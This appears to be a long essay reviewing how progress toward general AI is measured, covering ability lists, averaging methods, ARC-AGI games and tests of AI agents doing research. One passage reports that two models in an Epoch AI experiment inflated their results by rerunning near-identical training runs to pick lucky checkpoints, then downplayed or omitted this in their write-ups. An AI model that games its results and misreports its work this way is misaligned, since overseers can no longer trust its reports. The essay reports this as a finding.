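The score also depends on how the abilities are weighted. Planning, which many critics consider a central weakness of language models, is worth one point, which GPT-5 received. Ten tests of speed, including reacting to a signal and moving a mouse pointer, are also worth one point each. The 16-ability version of the theory treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but this list splits them, which gives long-term memory 20 points. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

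Graders also have to decide what counts as memory. ChatGPT was already saving notes about its users when GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and document search "capability contortions", meaning ways of using one strength to hide a weakness. They suggest that real long-term memory might need a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. A system from late 2026 with well-kept notes could probably recall a name from yesterday or a grocery list, but it isn't clear how many of the ten points Hendrycks and colleagues would give it for that.

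### How to average the scores

Adding up the scores lets strengths in some abilities offset any weakness in others. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could total 90% with a zero for memory storage, and that this kind of amnesia would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter calculation that uses a family of averages:

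$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score for ability $i$. With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies all $n$ scores and takes the $n$th root. The lower $p$ is, the more the weakest scores pull the result down. Fourati calculates the average for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. The last two rows of this table apply the same method to invented systems:

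| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full marks for nine abilities, zero for one | 90% | 0% | 38% |

The geometric mean is based on the product of the scores, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage makes its geometric mean zero, however good it is at mathematics. Scoring three points for memory storage instead would raise its ordinary average by three percentage points and its geometric mean by 54.

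Fourati actually reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but only because the calculation replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Replacing it with a hundredth of full marks would give 39%. No memory test can tell a millionth from nothing, so the geometric mean is of little use for a profile like this. Fourati's combined measure is less sensitive, and would fall only from 24% to about 22% if the zero stayed a zero. (Fourati's scores for GPT-5 also add up to 58% instead of 57%, which makes little difference.)

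Fourati argues that 24% is more realistic than 57% because it is closer to the scores of two versions of GPT-5 on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since those scores depend on how hard the test's designers made the puzzles.

A better reason for a strict average is that many jobs need all the abilities together. An assistant that forgets everything overnight can't learn a job, however well it writes. But a person with severe amnesia would also get a geometric mean of zero on this list, and such people can still reason. A strict average is therefore a better measure of whether a system could replace a worker than of how intelligent it is.

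### Scores of newer models

The 57% score is for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and doesn't describe the systems of late 2026. In August 2026, the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved a lot since GPT-5 on other measures. Epoch AI puts GPT-5 at 150 on its Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.5. The index isn't a percentage, and nobody can convert its scores into points on the list of ten abilities.

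Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, come closer to an update. They first gave models from 2024 parts of a standard adult IQ test. Most scored in the top 2% of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, and all but one scored in the bottom 1% on visual reasoning. The researchers then wrote similar but harder tests and gave them to six Gemini models. These are the results for three of the six:

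| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put numbers in order | 61% | 100% | 100% |
| Algebra described in words | 46% | 90% | 97% |
| The same algebra in pictures | 31% | 69% | 97% |
| Complete a visual pattern | 29% | 62% | 80% |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 53% | 63% | 80% |

The algebra questions present balanced scales in either words or pictures. If three triangles balance three crosses, for example, one triangle balances one cross. Both versions use the same mathematics, so the difference between their scores shows how much difficulty the pictures add.

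Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' visual organisation has remained "largely stagnant" and that more scale alone may not overcome limits in their architecture. Their figures for the newest model don't fit this conclusion well. The gap between the two algebra tests had disappeared, and the score for finding missing parts had risen from 63.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 79.6%. Each visual test has fewer than 50 questions, so a single score could be off by about 12 points, but the upward trend appears in all three visual tests. The researchers also mention too little visual training data as a possible reason for the slower progress on pictures.

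### One breakthrough and ordinary engineering

Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, thinks the missing points are attainable. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, sort advances in AI into three sizes: ordinary research and engineering, standard breakthroughs such as the first reasoning models, and paradigm shifts such as the transformer. They expect ordinary research and engineering to supply nearly everything GPT-5 lacked. The exception is continual learning, which they think will require one standard breakthrough.

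On this view, ordinary engineering has to supply 33 of the 43 missing points. Khoja and Hiscott cite the speed of recent improvements as evidence. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. They also point out that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they received the puzzles as text, so the models' main problem there was seeing the puzzles rather than reasoning about them.

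One of Khoja and Hiscott's expectations has already come true. When they wrote, the best models did only slightly better than guessing on IntPhys 2, which tests whether models can tell if events in a video are physically possible. LeCun and others thought this kind of understanding might need a more fundamental advance, but Khoja and Hiscott said they would not be surprised if ordinary engineering brought big improvements. GPT-6 Astra later scored 77%.

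The breakthrough in continual learning is harder to judge. Companies have released much better note-keeping since then, but Khoja and Hiscott wanted a dedicated memory system, perhaps one that makes lasting changes to the model's weights. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a model would have to lose fewer than five points in total, so it would need more than half of the points for memory storage.

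If Khoja is right and the new memory system works with a language model at the core, the wide reading of "not enough" is wrong. The middle reading would be right about models like GPT-5, because they would need the memory system as an extra part.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published a different list in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others. The list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and Burnell and colleagues call it a starting point.

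They propose to compare an AI system with people in three stages:

1. Test the system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be unpublished, so that the system can't have trained on the answers, and an independent party should check them and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults who have finished at least secondary school.
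3. For each faculty, work out what share of these people the system outperforms.

This gives ten separate comparisons with people instead of one total score. A system that scores below the median person on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one that scores above the median on all of them would probably do well in many situations.

Beating the median on all ten faculties is a high bar that the typical person would not meet. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. The actual share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

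Burnell and colleagues test what a system can do, not how it does it. For example, if a system remembers what it learned last month, it doesn't matter whether it changed its weights or kept notes. They also want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside. The ARC Prize Foundation, by contrast, excluded harnesses from its official scores.

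Testing whole systems has a drawback, which Burnell and colleagues acknowledge. The same model will seem more intelligent with a better harness, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator. And if a system can look up historical dates on the Internet, a memory test becomes a search test. So if a system that relied on a language model for its main decisions matched people on all ten faculties, the wide reading would be false, but the middle reading would remain unsettled, because the scores would not show whether the model had needed its tools.

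Burnell and colleagues use "generation", one of the ten abilities, to mean producing output such as speech, text, movements or mouse clicks. It covers how well a system carries out an action, not how it chooses one. A generative model, by contrast, models the probability distribution of data. A robot arm that follows a hand-written program has some generation in DeepMind's sense but contains no generative model. Researchers used Chinchilla, a generative model, to compress images without having to create new images. A language model's predictions can also contribute to reasoning, memory and social cognition, so the list does not imply that generative models supply only one tenth of general intelligence.

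The paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so the framework came without scores for real ones. Good tests were also missing for half of the abilities on its list. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with results due on June 1. The framework describes what a fair comparison would require, but it can't be used to measure how close any system is to AGI until such tests exist, along with scores from a representative group of people.

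### What a human list can show

People who do well on some mental tests usually do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this older work. But the psychologists' results describe differences among people and may not carry over to machines. A person with perfect scores in mathematics and writing would very likely be able to remember yesterday, but GPT-5 had those scores and could not. A single total score is therefore much less informative about such a system than about a person.

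Factor analysis can also miss abilities that matter. It finds which scores vary together, so it can't detect an ability that all adults have to the same degree. Every healthy adult knows that a ball still exists when it rolls behind a box, so there is no reason to test for this in an IQ test, but AI systems can lack such knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues do include a test of implausible videos, but they had to take it from AI research.

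A test may measure something different in a machine than in a person. Aguilera Briones points out that a standard procedure makes a human test repeatable, but does not establish that the test measures the same ability in an AI. For example, the number-memory part of the human IQ test stops at eight or nine items because few people can hold more. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used up to 1,600, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes. The numbers stay in the model's context window, so the test measures how accurately it can copy and sort text it can still access. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also warn against assuming that abilities are related in the same way in brains and in models.

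Even people don't need every ability on the list to have general intelligence. Someone born blind would lose the ten points for visual processing and probably most of the four for visual working memory, but can have normal general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues think some parts of human cognition probably won't matter for AI. They also note that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers.

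These objections matter less if general AI means matching people, because any ability that most people have and a system lacks then counts against the system. They matter more if the aim is to find out which parts a machine needs to think well. Researchers would then have to remove or add an ability and measure what else changes. Burnell and colleagues agree that the links between the faculties they list and real-world performance still need testing.

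### The 76% survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

The survey had 475 respondents. 67% gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% gave a corporate research environment, and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning. If a similar share answered the question on general AI, the 76% represents about 200 of 260 people. TechSpot and others have reported it as a share of all 475.

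The wording is also broader than most summaries suggest. The question was about scaling up "current AI approaches", which include reward training, tools and anything else in use at the time, as well as language models. Someone who thinks language models need one new kind of memory could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a language model to be the core of a general AI. The result therefore shows that most respondents expected new ideas to be necessary, but not which of the three readings of "not enough" they held.

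Almost 62% of respondents also estimated that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that they follow explicit rules, as a planning program does. It is unclear how anyone would measure that share, but Gemini 3.1 Pro later matched the best classical planners without any symbolic software, which counts against the estimate for planning. The evidence from mathematics is more mixed, because the leading results of 2026 relied on language models for the ideas and on Lean, a symbolic program, to check the proofs.

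AAAI's panel worked on the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when reasoning models were new. The survey is a good record of what researchers believed then, but it is now old.

A 2026 comment in *Nature* argued almost the opposite, that human-level AI is already here. Much of this disagreement again comes from differing definitions, since performing well across many tasks is an easier standard to meet than having every human ability.

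### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts by well-known researchers differ by years. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said general AI was about a decade away. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had said AI would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. Khoja and Hiscott, who report both statements, point out that such forecasts are hard to compare because people disagree about what general AI is.

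Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forecast in October 2026 that general AI was two to three years away, though he said gaps remained. His range, late 2028 to late 2029, is close to the date by which Khoja gave general AI even odds of arriving. In August 2025, Hassabis had singled out memory as a key missing capability.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd,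 who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

This record is a good reason to distrust predictions that models will stay bad at a particular test. It is less relevant to the 76%, because AAAI asked whether a method would ever be enough, not how fast it would improve. A steep rise in mathematics scores also doesn't show that models will develop lasting memory, since mathematics provides clear answers to train on, unlike a year of learning on the job.

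Todd's results also suggest that Hassabis may be a little too optimistic, as company leaders have been, but 18 months is a short record for judging a forecast two or three years ahead. Khoja's forecast will be easier to check than most because it includes a list of abilities, a score and two dates. Someone will still have to grade the models and decide whether a good set of notes counts as memory.

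## Tests on unfamiliar games and unpublished research problems

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles and co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. A list of abilities instead records what a system can already do. Suppose two players reach the same standard at a card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. They would score equally on a test of skill, but Chollet would call the first player far more intelligent, provided that neither already knew a similar game.

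On this view, a developer with enough training data can train a model to do well at almost any known task, so a fair test has to use unfamiliar ones. Researchers have tried games without instructions and research questions with no published answers. The best score on the games rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months of 2026. Agents have done much worse on the research questions.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

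Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with one colour. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, but all of them require only basic ideas about objects, shapes and counting.

The history in *ARC-AGI-3* supports the narrow reading that a base model alone is not enough. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Base models still did poorly on the puzzles as the models grew larger. In 2024, competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training on the examples in each puzzle. Reasoning models then made rapid progress.

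In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for those in the first version. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Those scores may overstate how well models learn from a few examples. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the numbers that ARC puzzles assign to colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. The foundation concluded that such puzzles were well represented in the training data. A developer could also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions millions of times, giving it extensive practice like that of the player with 20 million games.

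### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and each level builds on the ones before it.

A game called cd82 illustrates the four abilities the benchmark tests. The player first has to explore to discover that one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. Modelling means working out that the bucket's angle determines which side gets the paint. Goal-setting means realising that the picture in the corner is a target to copy. The player then has to plan the right sequence of turns and dips.

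The score for a level depends on the number of actions:

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the AI took and $h$ is the median for people who finished the level. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the median person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer actions than the median person earns only a small bonus, which can't push the score for a game above 100%.

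Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If an AI matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as people do on the fourth and fails the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person would score lower. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

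### Scores below 1%

At release, the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 6.7%, so these models rarely did even that. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of the two models and found three common failures:

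- **They noticed effects without finding the rule.** In cd82, Opus knew by its fourth step that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never combined the two facts into a way of copying the target.
- **They mistook the game for a familiar one.** GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on that theory.
- **They won a level without understanding it.** Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept clicking.

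Opus tended to stick with a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often produced the right one and then moved on to others. These failures looked like good evidence that language models could not build a world model of something new.

In July, OpenAI instead attributed part of the problem to the foundation's test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its visible reply. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

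OpenAI did not report a similar rerun for GPT-5.5, but that model often reopened settled questions, as would be expected if it kept losing its earlier reasoning. The foundation replied that it tests every model the same way to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder.

Newer models also scored higher under the foundation's own conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.2% for Anthropic's new model on July 24.

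### GPT-6 Astra with and without its earlier reasoning

In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, much like OpenAI's July set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

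| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same in both columns, so Astra could already learn these games. Much of what it lacked in the standard harness was a good record of what it had seen and thought. This is strong evidence that poor memory during a task can look like poor reasoning.

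It doesn't fully isolate the effect of memory, though, because the provider adapter changes two things at once. The bottom row suggests that retained reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, the model should have little or no hidden reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose by more than 60 points. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of that gain.

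The standard harness also tests how well a model writes notes to itself. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it puts them in an unfamiliar situation. The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, also come from runs at different effort levels. A cleaner experiment would switch retained reasoning and compaction on and off separately, keep the effort level the same, and run each combination several times.

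Keeping the reasoning is a very modest addition to a model. In an ordinary token-sampling loop, a model can see everything it wrote earlier until the context window fills up. The standard harness removes the earlier reasoning, and the provider adapter restores it. Only compaction is clearly an outside part. For tasks as short as these games, the result therefore counts against the middle reading, that a reward-trained model needs substantial outside parts. It provides little evidence about remembering a job for months.

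Astra's notes also show that the main failure seen in the spring had largely disappeared. The model turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. One note read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two mechanisms in sequence. In a third harness, which let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for moving guards, and checked their predictions against what happened. Astra, a language model, was building and testing a world model while it played, without a separate component trained for the purpose.

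With the provider adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

### What beating the games means

In April, *ARC-AGI-3* had argued that reasoning models could automate only domains that their base model knew well and whose answers could be checked exactly. It took this as a sign that their reasoning, unlike people's, was tied to their knowledge. It also said that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach".

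The games were meant to make prior knowledge as little help as possible. By the paper's standard, an AI would beat them if it matched human efficiency on private games it had never seen. Astra did so within five months, at least when it kept its reasoning. This is good evidence against the claim that reasoning models can't adapt to new tasks. It isn't direct evidence about innovation, because learning a designer's hidden rules is much easier than finding an idea that changes a science.

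The main doubt is how much a score reflects practice on similar games. The paper warned that developers could train models on large numbers of invented games in the same style, and 25 of the real games are public. The private games deliberately use different mechanics, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out. The score counts only the actions a model takes during the test, so 20 million practice games beforehand would not count. Applying Chollet's definition properly would require knowing what the model had learned before the test, which companies don't publish.

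The foundation does not call Astra a general AI. It said at launch that a top score would not prove a system was one, and it points out that the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It also thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, where Astra still fell well short. The score also leaves out cost. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13.

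Several other models had caught up by November 20, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. *Results* doesn't specify which harness produced these scores, but its figure for GPT-6 matches the score obtained with the provider adapter. The foundation used to exclude harnesses from its official scores but now reports both conditions.

Smaller models are still far behind. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on the games. A model can evidently be good at inferring a rule from given examples without being good at discovering rules by acting.

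### Inventing a training method

Research problems aren't divided into levels as games are, and the researcher often has to decide what counts as success. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI could invent a method for training language models as good as one that people had recently found. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each, but no internet access.

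The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reward training gives the model one score per attempt, which can show that a program failed but not where. SDPO also uses the error message. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the message included in its input, and training moves its original prediction for each token towards the better-informed one. A failed attempt can therefore provide much more training information than a single score of zero.

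Neither model found anything comparable to SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after correcting for the slowdown and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task, and most of that 15% seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

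A lack of ideas can't fully explain the failure, because the models also had trouble making a known idea work. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out later and were probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the best score of any model with a partial, unattributed reconstruction of SDPO, but still did not match the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after some bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper.

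The models seem to have had too little skill and honesty in research, which further training might improve. The results don't clearly point to any of the proposed missing parts. The models had a score to improve, plenty of computing time and the ability to run experiments. A stricter checker that reran each method on fresh data would have exposed the false gains but would not have produced a better method.

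SDPO was also a high standard to meet, because it succeeded and its inventors thought it worth publishing, while many human research ideas fail. Epoch AI's comparison doesn't measure how often a good researcher with the same 3,000 hours would have matched SDPO.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on a whole research project, using the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how to describe and control the personalities of language models. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was trained on.

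An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and separate computing power for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. They scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers, although people fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

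The agents ran into trouble after their first experiments failed. The agent working on tables tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence, and then argued that no such detector could work. It still had about 110 hours left. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their usage budget remaining.

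An AI reviewer read the drafts over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but neither started again with a new approach.

These failures point to different causes. The agents gradually stopped following instructions about page limits and exploration time. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the agents losing track of the instructions when the harness compressed the context, a memory problem that better notes might fix. They also cite an Epoch AI test in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played an unfamiliar board game 30 times with a notepad and did not improve. So a notepad isn't enough if the model can't work out which lessons to write down or how to use them.

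Agents' poor use of time may come from training on human text. An agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, but the text it learned from describes people, who can't work that fast. Experience with long projects could correct this.

The cause of the agents' failure to abandon a bad approach is harder to identify. The failure resembles what Chang expects from a language model without a coordination layer, the part that would decide when to revise. But the agents already had a reviewer. They could also start helpers with a clean context to try something new, though they rarely used them for that. Adding a reviewer did not give the model the judgment to act on the reviewer's verdicts.

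People acquire that judgment over years of seeing which projects work, so learning from experience is a plausible remedy. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might provide the reward for this training. The researchers can't yet tell whether the reviewers recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

The evidence comes from only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own answers for comparison. The core team is also openly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself explosively. But the main failures recurred when the team repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. This time the agent spent its whole $3,000 in about two days, mostly on trying ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

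An earlier test, *ResearchGym* (2026), found similar impatience and overconfidence in an agent based on GPT-5. It gave the agent the data and baseline programs from five published papers but withheld the papers' methods. The agent improved on a baseline in only one of 15 attempts.

### Research with a score

Opus 4.8 has also done well at research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Opus 4.8 agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy. Public benchmarks measured each behaviour. The agents proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, checked the scores and tried again.

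The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and to larger models. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas at the start didn't improve the results.

The same model wrote the two rejected papers, so the difference lies in the task. With fast, reliable scores, the agents could tell when an approach had failed, which they couldn't judge on the open questions. But a score isn't always enough, since the models in Epoch AI's test had one too. Those models had to match a successful published method, while the agents here had to beat what people could develop in a working day.

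Newer models still do worse on open-ended work than their test scores suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which had both mastered the unfamiliar games.
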